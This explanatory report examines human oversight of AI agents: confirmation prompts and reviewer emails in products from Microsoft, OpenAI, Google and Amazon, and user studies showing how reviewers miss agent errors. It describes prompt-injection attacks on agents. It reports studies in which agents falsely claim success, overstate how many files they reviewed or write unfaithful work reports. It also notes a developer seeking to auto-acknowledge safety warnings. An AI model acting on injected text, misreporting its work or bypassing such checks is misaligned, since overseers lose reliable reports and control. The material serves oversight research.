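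According to the European Commission, online platforms in the EU have reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users appealed through the platforms' own procedures. Many of those decisions concerned posts rather than accounts, so Anthropic's lower figure does not show that its bans are more accurate.

OpenAI's figures measure different things from Anthropic's. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 child-safety reports and 620 government requests for non-content data in the first half of 2026. OpenAI says in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) that it has disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024. A network can include many accounts, so this number cannot be compared with Anthropic's number of bans.

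Anthropic's regular counts leave out warnings and suspensions and do not separate agents from chat. They also give no error rate for bans or measure of how often two reviewers agree on the same case. OpenAI's enforcement policies include neither measure. Anthropic's separate *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only certain features of Claude.ai, its chat service.

A provider could estimate how often it bans accounts wrongly and how often it dismisses real misuse by having a second reviewer judge a random sample of banned accounts and dismissed flags without seeing the original decisions. Disagreements would show where reviewers find intent hardest to judge. The check would still miss harmful accounts that no monitor had flagged, and two reviewers could believe the same cover story.

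## Products that stop and ask a person before an action

Providers usually ban an account after at least some of the harm has happened, but several companies also offer agents that stop before certain actions and wait for a person's answer. These products differ in who receives the question, how much that person can see, and what happens if nobody replies.

### Copilot Studio's emails to a reviewer

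Organisations use Microsoft Copilot Studio to build their own agents, which can operate websites and Windows programs through its computer-use tool. Microsoft recommends the tool mainly for agents that work in the background, so nobody may be at the screen when something goes wrong. The maker, who builds and configures the agent, can therefore name reviewers for Copilot Studio to email, and can set a deadline for their answer. Microsoft calls this human supervision.

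In the design that Microsoft described in January 2026, the model checked screenshots for instructions that could change its behaviour. Previously, a detection ended the run immediately. Under the new design, reviewers received an email and judged whether the flag was genuine. They answered "Yes" to let the run proceed or "No" to stop it. The run also stopped if nobody answered before the deadline.

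Asking a person about flags of this kind can't stop more attacks than halting on every one. In the earlier example, halting on every flag would stop twice as many dangerous actions as the reviewer did, but it would also stop about 100 harmless ones. Asking a person may still be reasonable, since people tend to abandon a tool that keeps stopping for no reason.

The email gave the names of the agent, the tool and the maker, along with the conversation ID and the deadline. Microsoft's list of the email's main contents includes neither a screenshot nor the suspicious text. To see the evidence, the reviewer had to copy the ID, open the agent's page in Copilot Studio, search for the run, find the right action and open a side panel, then return to the email to answer. Microsoft told reviewers to look carefully first, but they could apparently click "Yes" without opening anything.

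Copilot Studio tied each run's record to the person who started it, so any other reviewer would probably receive the email requesting review but be unable to open the record. In an April 2026 guide, Microsoft acknowledged that such a reviewer cannot properly verify the request. By then it had changed who received the emails. From mid-January, according to Microsoft, only the person who started the run got one. By March, Microsoft was sending them only to the tool's maker, except when the agent used the end user's credentials. In that case, the email went to the person who had set up the connection, if the maker had also named that person as a supervisor.

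The recipient can now see the record but may not be the best person to judge it. For example, someone in IT who built an invoice agent knows which buttons it should press, but may not know whether the company owes a supplier money. The email no longer goes to the accounts clerk, who does know.

Microsoft also expanded the feature in January to let the agent ask for confirmation or missing information. This can raise the catch rate because the agent now stops where it would otherwise have continued. For a short time, the only active model on Microsoft's list did not support the feature, but by May the list included two that did. The email now had a text box and a direct link to the run, and the reviewer could answer by email or beside the record. They typed "Yes" or "No" to a request for confirmation, or supplied the missing value.

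The text box also creates a risk. Microsoft warns that the agent may ask for information it should not have, and tells reviewers not to send passwords or card numbers. A hijacked agent could presumably ask for a password in the same email, and the request would come from a system the reviewer trusts.

### When the model decides whether to ask

Copilot Studio's agent asks a person for help when its model decides that help is needed. In a June 2026 FAQ, Microsoft warns that these requests may not appear when a person would want them, and that they do not enforce a maker's own rules. Even if a maker writes "always ask before sending an email", the agent might not ask. Microsoft recommends stronger controls alongside the requests, such as accounts with few permissions and lists of allowed websites.

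Some of Microsoft's other advice makes agents less likely to ask questions. In its April guide, Microsoft suggests that makers who want a form submitted tell the agent it need not ask for permission. One sample task has the agent copy an invoice into a web form and submit it with "no confirmation needed". This makes sense for a routine task with a trusted form. But if a maker copies the wording into an agent that handles unfamiliar invoices, the agent is less likely to ask for the confirmation that might expose a false invoice.

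*Computer-using agents in Microsoft Copilot Studio are now generally available* (Lazrek, 2026) announced that computer use had left preview on 13 May 2026. Human supervision has probably left preview too, although the warnings about its reliability remain. Microsoft's page on human supervision still had a preview label in early May, but Lazrek lists "human-in-the-loop checkpoints" among the released features, and the June list of questions describes human supervision without a preview label. Microsoft's *What's new in Copilot Studio* records the release of computer use but does not mention human supervision.

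Microsoft's *Enabling makers to require human approval for tool calls* (2026), a roadmap entry published on 1 September, describes a planned switch that would make an agent wait for a person's approval whenever it calls a chosen tool, regardless of the agent's instructions. The person could approve the call once, approve it for the whole session or deny it. Microsoft gives payments as an example. It planned to release the switch in September.

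This would suit a tool that does one thing, such as sending a payment. It seems less useful for computer use, where one tool can do almost anything on the screen. With a switch for the whole tool, the person would presumably be asked once, before the agent opens the browser and before anyone knows which account number it will type, and approval for the session would cover even more.

### OpenAI's questions to the user

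OpenAI's browser agents ask the person who gave them the task for confirmation. In one example from OpenAI, a user asked Operator to delete every email under a label for GitHub notifications. Operator selected the emails, told the user it was about to delete them and asked whether to proceed. The user could compare a screenshot of the selection with what they had asked for.

OpenAI tested whether Operator asks for confirmation before risky actions, using 607 tasks in 20 categories. Operator asked in 92% of the cases that needed confirmation, on average. OpenAI estimated that confirmations cut the risk from the model's mistakes by about 90%. If the two figures cover similar actions, that estimate holds only if users stop nearly every mistake they are asked about. If they stopped only half, the reduction would be about 46%.

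Besides having Operator ask for confirmation, OpenAI trained it to refuse bank transactions and high-stakes decisions. Operator refused 94% of such tasks in a set of artificial examples. It asked the user to take over the browser to enter passwords and payment details, and took no screenshots while the user typed. This protects the password but leaves a gap in the trace, so later investigators cannot see what the user did.

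Watch mode covered the sites where OpenAI expected mistakes to do more damage, such as email. OpenAI has kept a version of it in Atlas, its web browser. According to OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas*, updated in June 2026, the agent pauses on certain sites, such as banking sites, to make sure the user is watching.

OpenAI's current cloud product is designed to work while the user is away. OpenAI merged Operator into ChatGPT agent, which it has since replaced with ChatGPT Work, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*. ChatGPT Work has a browser on a remote computer, which keeps working after users close their own browser. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* does not mention watch mode. The agent pauses when it needs information, a sign-in or a confirmation, and the user can answer in the chat from a phone.

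Users approve websites and actions separately. By default, the agent asks before it opens any new site. A user can instead let ChatGPT check each address and ask only about those that look unsafe, or allow every site, which OpenAI advises against. Even on an allowed site, the agent should ask before an action that is hard to reverse or that commits the user to something, such as booking a flight or making a payment.

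In July 2026, this browser could not sign in to websites or make payments. Notebookcheck reports that it gained sign-in on 25 August, and OpenAI now gives payment as an example of an action that needs confirmation. A confirmation request has thus replaced a fixed limit, so protection now depends on the agent asking and the user noticing what is wrong. In July, OpenAI advised users to check the website, the recipient, the item or date, and the price before confirming, which they can do only if the request shows these details.

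The interface can also show a task's status incorrectly. OpenAI warned in July that a task on an iPhone might still appear paused after the user had approved an action, and that the final screenshot was sometimes blank even though the task had finished. A user who thought the task had failed and started it again could, for example, make the same booking twice.

### Google and Amazon leave the question to developers

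Google provides its computer-use models to developers, who build the screen where a person approves or denies an action. With each proposed click or keystroke, Google can return a safety decision that allows the action, blocks it or requires confirmation. Its newer models also return a short statement of intent explaining why the model chose the action. If confirmation is required, the developer's program asks the user. If the user denies the action, the program can send the model different feedback or end the interaction, according to Google Cloud's *Computer Use model and tool*.

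Google also treats a missing safety decision as permission. This keeps routine replies short, but a program that lost the decision through a bug would carry out an action that should have waited for confirmation. Developers can also switch off some of Google's safety policies. Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini Docs* (2026), a third-party log of changes to Google's documentation, reports that Google added a warning in June that this may not remove every request for confirmation, so programs must still be able to handle those requests.

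OpenAI's model for developers similarly pauses when a safety check raises a warning, and it continues only after the developer's program acknowledges the warning. Microsoft, which also offers the model to its customers, lists three checks, which look for malicious instructions in the screenshot, websites that seem irrelevant to the task, and sensitive websites. In *Computer tool has unacknowledged safety check*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer who kept getting the error for unacknowledged warnings asked how to stop it or have the model ignore it. A program could presumably acknowledge every warning automatically, without showing any to a person. One of OpenAI's own sample programs instead stops when the model requests a safety check.

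Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for building AI applications, has two forms of review for its agents. Both apply to functions, which are named operations such as "request leave", rather than to clicks. One form is user confirmation. According to AWS, Amazon's cloud business, the agent pauses before a particular function and sends the function's name and values to the developer's application, which asks the user for a yes or no. AWS's *Get user confirmation before invoking action group function* recommends this as protection against prompt injection.

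The other form is return of control. The agent chooses the function to call and its values, but Bedrock does not run the function. Instead, as AWS's *Return control to the agent developer by sending elicited information* explains, Bedrock sends this information back to the developer, whose application can show it to a person, check it against other data, change a value or reject the call. AWS demonstrated both forms with an agent that requests time off for employees. If the agent asks for Monday to Thursday and the employee wanted Friday too, return of control lets the employee correct the date. With user confirmation, the employee can only reject the request and explain the problem to the agent.

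### What happens when nobody answers

The table compares the designs. The entries for Google and Amazon depend partly on what the developer builds.

| Design | Trigger | Recipient | Information shown | Choices | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot Studio, early January 2026 | Model detects malicious instructions in screenshots | Named reviewers | Email with names, conversation number and deadline; screenshots only for the person who started the run | Proceed or stop | Run stops at the deadline |
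| Copilot Studio, May 2026 | Model judges that it needs confirmation or information | Usually the tool's maker | Email with the request and a link to the run's record | Yes, no or a typed answer | Run stops at the deadline |
| Operator's watch mode | Agent enters a sensitive site | User | The live browser | Watch or intervene | Agent pauses until the user returns |
| ChatGPT Work's cloud browser | Agent is about to take a consequential action | User | Request in the chat | Confirm or decline; take over the browser | Task stays paused |
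| Gemini computer use | Google's safety system requires confirmation | User, through the developer's program | Proposed action, with the model's intent in newer versions | Confirm or deny | Program should not carry out the action |
| Bedrock user confirmation | Agent reaches a function that needs approval | User, through the developer's application | Function name and values | Yes or no | Function does not run |
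| Bedrock return of control | Agent reaches an action set to return control | Developer's application, which may ask a person | Function name and values, plus anything the application adds | Run, change or reject | Function does not run unless the application runs it |

None of these designs lets an action proceed when the reviewer doesn't respond. That is the right default for irreversible actions, since an attacker could otherwise get one through by waiting until the reviewer was away.

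Stopping can still do damage. An agent moving 50 customer records between two systems may have copied 30 and deleted 10 of the originals when it reaches a suspicious page and stops. If the run ends at the deadline, someone has to work out which records are where. The maker can reduce this problem by having the agent copy every record before deleting any. An attacker who cannot hijack the agent could also plant text that triggers the check, to halt the organisation's work every night.

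A pause without a deadline keeps the work from being lost, but the page may change before the user answers. Suppose ChatGPT Work finds a flight for £180 and asks for confirmation at six in the evening, and the user answers the next morning. By then the fare may have risen, or the airline's site may have signed the user out. Because the user approved a booking at £180, the agent should check the page again before it pays. The same problem can occur in Copilot Studio before the deadline passes, because a run resumes from the step where it paused. With a longer deadline, fewer runs expire, but the page is more likely to have changed by the time the reviewer approves the action.

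### A payment to a new recipient

Suppose a fraudster sends a company an invoice for £4,800 that appears to come from its regular printing firm but gives a new bank account number. The company's agent reads the invoice and prepares the payment.

Microsoft says that computer use in Copilot Studio is not intended for financial transactions, so a careful company would not set it up this way. If one did, the agent would open the PDF invoice and type the name, account number and amount into the payment form. A check for malicious instructions would not catch the false number, because the invoice contains no instruction to the agent. The agent might not ask for confirmation, especially if the maker told it to submit the form without asking.

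If the agent does ask, the maker gets an email and follows the link to the run. Everything looks correct, because the screenshots show the same account number on the invoice and the completed form. The maker could discover the fraud only by comparing that number with the one the company used last time, which the agent never looked up. The maker types "Yes", and the money goes to the fraudster. If the maker is on holiday, the run stops at the deadline and the company keeps its money, but the run would also have stopped if the invoice were genuine.

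In the Bedrock design, the agent calls a payment function with the printer's name, the account number, the amount and the invoice number, instead of filling in a form. Return of control sends these values to the company's application before any money moves. The application looks up the printer in the company's records, finds a different account number and shows both numbers to a clerk in accounts. The clerk telephones the printer on the number already on file, learns that it has not changed banks and rejects the payment.

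Letting the reviewer change a value also helps when the agent misreads something. OpenAI found that Operator often misread long, random-looking strings when it copied them from the screen, and an account number is a shorter string of the same kind. If the invoice were genuine and the agent had misread one digit, the clerk could correct the digit and let the payment go ahead. With user confirmation, the clerk would have to say no and hope the agent read the number correctly the second time.

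Most of the protection in the Bedrock version comes from the lookup, which the company's developers had to write. If the application showed the clerk only the agent's four values, the clerk would know little more than the maker did. Bedrock also needs a payment function to call, and companies often choose computer-use agents because their old software has no such function. A developer who uses Google's tool can get some of the same protection, because the developer's own program performs each click. Before the final click, the program can read the completed form and compare the account number with the company's records.

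### Judging a flag from an excerpt

A reviewer away from the screen can judge some flags well. The user who asked Operator to delete the GitHub notifications needs to see only the label and the number of emails selected, which both fit on a phone screen. The user already knows what the agent should do, so the excerpt only has to show what it is about to do.

Prompt injection is harder for a reviewer to recognize. Microsoft warned in January that a check might respond to several pieces of context together, so the screenshot shown with the request might contain nothing malicious. A reviewer who sees an ordinary page could easily dismiss the flag as a false alarm, even if the agent had read a planted instruction ten steps earlier. Even a screenshot that includes the instruction may not help if the attacker wrote it in pale grey on white, which the model can read but a person may overlook.

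Being at the screen only partly solves this. In the ChatGPT desktop app's built-in browser, the user and ChatGPT see the same page, according to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*. A user who has followed the whole task may remember the strange comment on an earlier page. But someone who sits down only when the request appears sees the same final page as a reviewer on a phone.

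A better excerpt would quote the suspicious text, name the page where the agent read it and place it beside the user's original instruction. For a payment, it would also show where the account number came from. The warning in the OpenAI forum thread contains only a code for malicious instructions and a general message. Quoting the text is risky because the attacker wrote it and may have aimed it at the reviewer too ("approved by head office, please confirm"). The request should make clear that the words came from a web page.

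When the excerpt is not enough, the reviewer needs a quick way to open the full record or the browser. Copilot Studio's link improves on its old search by number, and ChatGPT Work can send a link for taking over the browser. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature* describes an August 2026 trial in which the cloud browser sometimes asked the reviewer to step in, but the screen had frozen or the login panel never appeared.

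## Experiments on what reviewers see and miss in an agent's record

Opening the full record helps only if the reviewer can find the mistake in it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies at Microsoft Research that tested this, each with 12 participants. The studies used Magentic-UI, Microsoft's research interface for an agent that browses the web, runs code and handles files.

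Magentic-UI shows the agent's plan, a line of text for every action, a summary of each group of actions, and screenshots. Users can click an icon beside an action to see its screenshot. They can also edit the plan or take over the browser, and the agent must get their approval before taking an irreversible action. This record is far more detailed than a request in an email or on a phone.

### Errors that survived the full trace

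Participants began by running three tasks at once, as users of slow agents often want to do. They could correct the agent and try again, so the table shows what person and agent achieved together. It excludes attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults.

| Task | Wrong results | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza from a named restaurant in the cart | 1 of 9 | The log listed an item that was not in the cart |
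| List every tuna appetizer on a recipe site | 5 of 10 | Usually, the agent did not scroll down to the appetizer recipes |
| Work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 | Most often, the agent estimated a ticket price it could not find |

In the pizza task, one participant added garlic puffs and fries to the order. The participant read and believed the log, which recorded that three items had gone into the cart. The cart held only two, so checking it would have exposed the error.

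The agent's errors in the aquarium task were less obvious. In six attempts the agent could not find the youth price and made one up. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. Three participants noticed that the aquarium charged different prices on different days. One wanted to use the average price, one the highest price and one only weekend prices. Only two participants noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington state. Magentic-UI had prompted one of them, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment.

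Some participants noticed a possible problem and carried on. One saw that the agent was not on the aquarium's official website and said, "I'm just gonna trust it." A clearer display can help people who overlook an error more than those who have decided not to check. Many participants also found the text and screenshots long and repetitive, and one said it was hard to go back after missing a point.

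These counts show that a person can have the full record and the power to intervene and still accept a wrong result. They are not general failure rates, because Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues chose tasks that sometimes caused errors. The study also had no comparison group working without the trace.

### One task in three displays

The researchers designed three summaries of the trace to shorten the review. The flowchart shows the agent's main steps as boxes joined by arrows. The citation display is a short text with underlined phrases that open the supporting screenshots. The specification lists the requirements for a correct answer, then the assumptions the agent made.

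The aquarium task shows how they differ. Suppose an adult ticket costs $35, the two-year-old enters free and an annual family pass costs $250. The agent cannot find the price for the five-year-old and guesses $20, when the real price is $28. It calculates the saving over four visits as

4 × (2 × $35 + $20) − $250 = $110.

With the real price, the saving is $142. The prices and the wording in the table are invented.

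| Display | What the reviewer sees | Where the guess is |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | Open the aquarium's website → find ticket prices → find pass price → multiply by four visits → subtract → $110 | Inside "find ticket prices" |
| Citation | Four visits cost $360 in *daily tickets*. A *family pass* costs $250, so the family saves $110. | Behind "daily tickets", in a screenshot that shows the adult price but no youth price |
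| Specification | Requirements: count all four people (ticked), count four visits (ticked), use the aquarium's own prices (not ticked). Assumptions: a youth ticket costs $20; the family lives outside Washington | On a line of its own |

The flowchart puts the steps of the calculation in the order a sensible person would plan them. The mistake is in a value that one step produced, so a reviewer who checks the order of the steps will find nothing wrong. When participants in the second study accepted wrong answers, they often explained that the process looked reasonable or logical. One wrote that they might have followed a similar process themselves.

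The citation display can lead to a related mistake, because a link to evidence looks reassuring before anyone opens it. Several participants did not look at every screenshot when a claim had more than one.

The specification shows the guess clearly, but only if the agent's record identifies it as a guess. The researchers wrote all the summaries by hand and followed the trace even where it was false. If the trace had falsely recorded that the agent found a youth price of $20, the specification would have shown a tick beside "use the aquarium's own prices".

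Participants did best with the specification. Each display came with three finished tasks, two answered wrongly and one correctly. Participants could also say they had too little information, and the researchers counted that reply as correct for some tasks. The counts below were calculated from the published percentages.

| Display | Correct judgements of wrong answers | Correct judgements of right answers | Average time |
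|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 | 6 min 31 s |
| Citation | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 | 6 min 30 s |
| Specification | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 | 8 min 45 s |

The flowchart and the specification differ by six judgements, but the displays may not account for all of that difference, because each was tested on different tasks. People with the flowchart judged a link to files on the dog genome, for instance, while people with the specification judged a list of gyms near a museum. People also spent about two minutes longer on each task with the specification. They opened the original trace eight times with it, compared with four times with the flowchart and twice with the citation display, so some of the improvement may have come from reading the trace.

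Eight participants ranked the displays by how well they supported checking, and on average they put the original Magentic-UI trace first. All 12 ranked the displays by overall preference, and the trace came last. People seem to know the detail is useful but still not want to read it.

### Faster checking and more confidence

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the specification with the full trace for a controlled comparison. Reviewers could click a requirement to see the text and screenshot that supported it. A green tick marked a requirement as met, a yellow question mark as unknown and a red cross as contradicted.

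Twelve new participants each judged eight finished tasks, four with the new interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half of the agent's answers were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per task and could look things up in a browser.

The researchers reported the differences as Hedges' g, which expresses the gap between two averages in standard deviations, a measure of how widely individual results spread. For two separate sets of results,

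g = J × (M₁ − M₀) / s, with J ≈ 1 − 3 / (4 × df − 1).

M₁ is the average with the new interface, M₀ is the average with the ordinary trace, and s is the pooled standard deviation. J is a correction for small samples, and df is the number of results minus two. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

When participants correctly identified a wrong answer, they took 230 seconds on average with the new interface and 271 with the ordinary trace. They were 41 seconds faster with the new interface, or 0.67 standard deviations, based on a pooled standard deviation of about 62 seconds. The published averages imply 13 such judgements with each interface, so the small-sample correction J is about 0.97 and Hedges' g is about −0.65, where a negative value means the new interface was faster.

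| Measure | Ordinary trace | New interface | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time when participants found an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | about −1.5 to 0.1 |
| Time over all judgements | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Accuracy | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence over all judgements, out of 7 | 4.17 | 4.60 | 0.56 | −1.19 to 2.51 |
| Confidence when participants missed an error | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | about 0 to 1.9 |

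Participants judged 35 of 48 answers correctly with the ordinary trace and 37 of 48 with the new interface. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers (54%) with each, so the gain came from accepting two more right answers. Participants who missed an error were more confident that nothing was wrong when they used the new interface.

The green ticks may explain part of this. They came from the agent's own reasoning, so a requirement still got a tick when the agent wrongly claimed to have met it. Participants also tended to check the parts that were easy to verify, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. The arithmetic in the aquarium example was correct (4 × $90 − $250 = $110).

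All these estimates are imprecise. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data, and every interval in the table includes zero or comes very close to it. A study would need roughly 1,700 judgements with each interface to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 73% to 77%. This one had 48, so it can't rule out a useful improvement.

A group of 12 people is better suited to finding problems than to measuring how common they are. A mistake that half of all users would make is almost certain to appear in a group that size, but there is a 78% chance of missing one that only 1 user in 50 would make. All the participants worked at a large technology company and knew something about agents, so the mistakes they made are probably not confined to beginners.

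### Code that passed its checks

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, followed 36 people as they reviewed a coding agent's work. Reviewing code differs from reviewing clicks on a screen, but the researchers recorded what people did to check the work, so we can see where a check failed.

Each participant completed six short Python tasks. In two, the agent wrote correct code. In another two, its code had a silent defect but passed the task's automated checks. In the last two, the code failed those checks, and a comment pointed out the problem. The researchers warned participants beforehand that the checks covered only basic functions.

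People readily noticed the visible failures, and they had to get a passing result before they could move on. They found and fixed the silent defects in only 28 (39%) of the 71 tasks with usable results. In 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Participants fixed some defects far more often than others. In a task that combined overlapping class bookings, the agent used "less than or equal to" instead of "less than", so the code merged two classes when one began exactly as the other ended. Only one of 12 participants fixed this. In a billing task, the agent failed to subtract refunds from a member's total, and nine of 12 fixed it. Average confidence was high in both tasks, at 4.08 and 4.50, so a participant's confidence was a poor indicator of whether the code was right.

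The researchers traced where each attempt to find a silent defect stopped. The table illustrates each kind of failure with the billing task, but its counts cover all 43 misses.

| Where checking failed | Misses | What it could look like in the billing task |
|---|---|---|
| The person relied on the supplied checks | 6 | The checks pass, and the person moves on |
| The person checked only in general terms | 23 | They rerun the example or ask the agent to "check" its code |
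| They tested a relevant but different risk | 5 | They test a cancelled charge, which the code handles correctly |
| They exposed the defect but did not recognise it | 5 | They test a charge with an equal refund and do not see that the total should be zero |
| They recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 | They see that refunds are wrong, but their correction fails |

Telling these people to check more would have helped few of them, because in 65 of the 71 tasks they had already done something beyond the required checks. In most of the failed attempts, they never tested anything specific to the task. Comparing the fraudster's invoice with the agent's payment form fails in the same way.

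Participants improved after the researchers showed them the results of their first three tasks. They fixed 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second. They were no more likely to do extra checks in the second round, but their checks exposed the defect more often, and they recognised it more often when they saw it. Their average confidence on these tasks fell only slightly, from 4.17 to 4.09. Few reviewers of real agents get this kind of feedback, because a reviewer who approves an error may never learn about it if nobody catches it later.

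A visible failure may also make people more careful, though perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure is based on only six people, and the tasks varied in difficulty, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive.

Participants with more Python skill fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. For reviewers of computer-use agents, knowing the work probably helps in the same way, so an accounts clerk would be more likely to notice a wrong payment than someone who has only used many agents.

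The researchers also looked for outward signs of careful review. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, but some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. They also spent a larger share of their time not typing on the tasks where they fixed the defect, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Eye movements and heart measurements did not reliably indicate careful review. Better sensors might therefore do little to help a feature like watch mode detect whether a user is reviewing well.

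Four of the six tasks began with faulty code, a far higher share than most reviewers see in a working day. Catch rates at work could be lower for that reason, or higher because real mistakes have worse consequences. One participant admitted making less effort because the tasks felt unimportant.

### Shortcuts in ordinary work

Laboratory tasks don't show how people review agents when they have deadlines. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers who used coding agents at work, most of them several times a week. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and 12 of the developers worked at Microsoft, the researchers' employer.

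The developers did much of their oversight before the agent started. They wrote standing instructions, listed things it must never delete, agreed on a plan with it and split large jobs into small ones. Unlike the participants in experiments on live supervision, they rarely watched the agent work. Because the jobs were small, they usually waited for the result and reviewed it.

Their reviews relied on four shortcuts:

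- They treated the agent's plan as a description of what it had done. One developer looked at the plan and the result and did not care what happened in between.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. Test results are much quicker to read than code, and one developer argued that with good enough tests nobody would need to look at the code at all.
- They skimmed. One looked over the names and inputs of the functions, then checked that the agent's work matched the reasons it had given.
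- They trusted the agent in areas they did not know. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier. He had reviewed every line, he said, and they "looked legit".

The experiments suggest how each of these checks can fail. The flowchart led people to approve a sound plan that the agent had carried out badly, and the tests missed the silent defects. Skimming to see whether the work matches the reasons will not catch an agent that faithfully follows a bad reason. Lack of knowledge is harder to get around, because the Go developer read the code and still had little basis for judging it. Another developer gave the same request to two agents and felt safer if they agreed. Comparing them can catch an error that only one makes, but two agents may well share a misunderstanding.

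The developers had understandable reasons for this. Agents produce a lot of code, and a developer may have to reread all of it after each correction because the agent can change other parts without being asked. Several developers also put more effort into review when the stakes were higher. One approved every line of code that colleagues would depend on, while another let the agent "run wild" on a prototype.

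The interviews don't measure how often the shortcuts let errors through, and the people interviewed were experienced and worked at well-funded companies. Developers can also rerun a test, whereas someone whose agent has booked a hotel or updated a customer's record often has no test to run. That person is likely to depend even more on the plan and the agent's report.

### When the agent says it has finished

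*CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) measured how far to trust an agent's final report. A computer-use agent attempted 361 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop work scored by a program. It fully completed 290 tasks and failed 71. In 64 of the failures it ended by claiming success, and in 61 of those it mentioned no obstacle. It never declared failure, although it had a command for doing so. Of the other seven failures, six reached the step limit and one was stopped by a content filter.

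A claim of success gave a reviewer almost no information beyond the agent's general record. The agent completed 80.3% of all tasks, and it had completed the task in 80.7% of the 331 runs that ended with a claim of success. The researchers found a similar pattern in a much weaker agent, which completed 32.1% of the tasks and was right in 44.9% of its claims of success.

The agent's working notes revealed more than its final report. In one run it wrote that it had been going in circles, and in another that it should declare the task infeasible, yet it marked both as done. Kumar and colleagues searched for phrases of this kind and found them in 59 of the 71 failed runs and 131 of the 290 successful ones. Of the runs with such a phrase, 31% failed, compared with 7% of the runs without one. Failed runs were also longer, which gave the agent more chances to write such a phrase, so run length accounts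 for part of the difference. Even so, a developer who leaves the agent's reasoning out of the record may be removing one of the few places where signs of trouble appear.

The researchers found no evidence that the agent was strategically deceiving anyone. They tested one main system on one benchmark and counted partly completed tasks as failures. The number of false claims is still hard to dismiss, especially for an agent that scored above the benchmark's human reference on average.

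Coding agents also overstate how much they have reviewed. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, the Tara Research Team (2026) asked agents built on 12 models to review every file in a set. In 67.9% of runs, the agent left some files unopened. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, its final response either claimed a complete review or did not mention that files had been skipped. The final response therefore misled the user about coverage in roughly 55% of all runs. Agents that falsely claimed to have read everything missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had read every file.

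The problem seems less frequent in real work, but still common. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) examined 435 reports from recorded sessions between developers and agents, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. In a separate set of cases, where the user had objected and the agent had admitted the problem, most of the claims overstated success. Sorting out such a problem took the user an average of 4.3 more messages.

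In one of these cases, a user reported that a database lacked certain tables. The agent added code to create them and said the tables would now exist before other parts of the program needed them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent had made the change, but its new code discarded every database command because each block of commands began with a comment. A reviewer who compared the report with the edited file would have seen the promised change in place, and it took a restart to show that the change did nothing.

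### Separating claims from records

Reviewers still need the agent's account, because its stated reasons can explain why it clicked where it did. Several participants in the Magentic-UI studies felt lost when a display separated the result from the steps that led to it. But a display causes problems when it presents the agent's claims in the same way as facts the surrounding program recorded.

For the pizza order, the difference would have been easy to notice if the reviewer had seen two lines, "The agent reports three items" and "The cart contains two items". For a review of files, the program can list the files the agent opened beside the agent's claim to have read them all. In the new Magentic-UI interface, a green tick could mean that something other than the agent had confirmed the requirement, and a different mark could show that only the agent says it has met the requirement. Model-written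 summaries for a provider's safety staff need a similar distinction between claims and confirmed facts.

These comparisons take work to build. An online shop may have no simple way for a program to read the contents of a cart, so the program has to rely on a screenshot. Magentic-UI sometimes took its screenshots before the page had loaded. Confirming that the cart holds three items also does not show that they are the three the user wanted.

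A second model can do some of this comparison. Yang and colleagues built a detector on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, that checks each claim in a coding agent's report against the record of its work. On 419 reports, the detector reached a macro-F1 score of 93%. Macro-F1 balances missed cases against false alarms and gives equal weight to faithful and unfaithful reports. The same model scored about 13 points lower when the researchers only asked it to find unfaithful claims. The detector also returns the evidence for each judgement, so a reviewer can go straight to the disputed line. It uses only what the agent did before writing the report, so it would not have had the decisive evidence in the database case, which came from the restart afterwards.

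## Two experiments on supervising a web agent as it works

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that a better display made reviewers of finished work faster at finding errors but no more likely to find them. A person who watches the agent as it works has a chance to stop it before it makes a mistake. Two experiments by overlapping teams tested how well people use that chance on the web. One compared ways of dividing the work between the person and the agent, and the other used websites built to trick whoever was using them.

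### Four strategies on the live web

*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 48 people in a live web environment. Researchers had mostly studied oversight one interface feature at a time, which made broader strategies hard to compare. Chen and colleagues therefore described each strategy by its delegation structure, roughly whether the person or the agent leads, and its engagement level, whether the person deals with single steps or with the plan.

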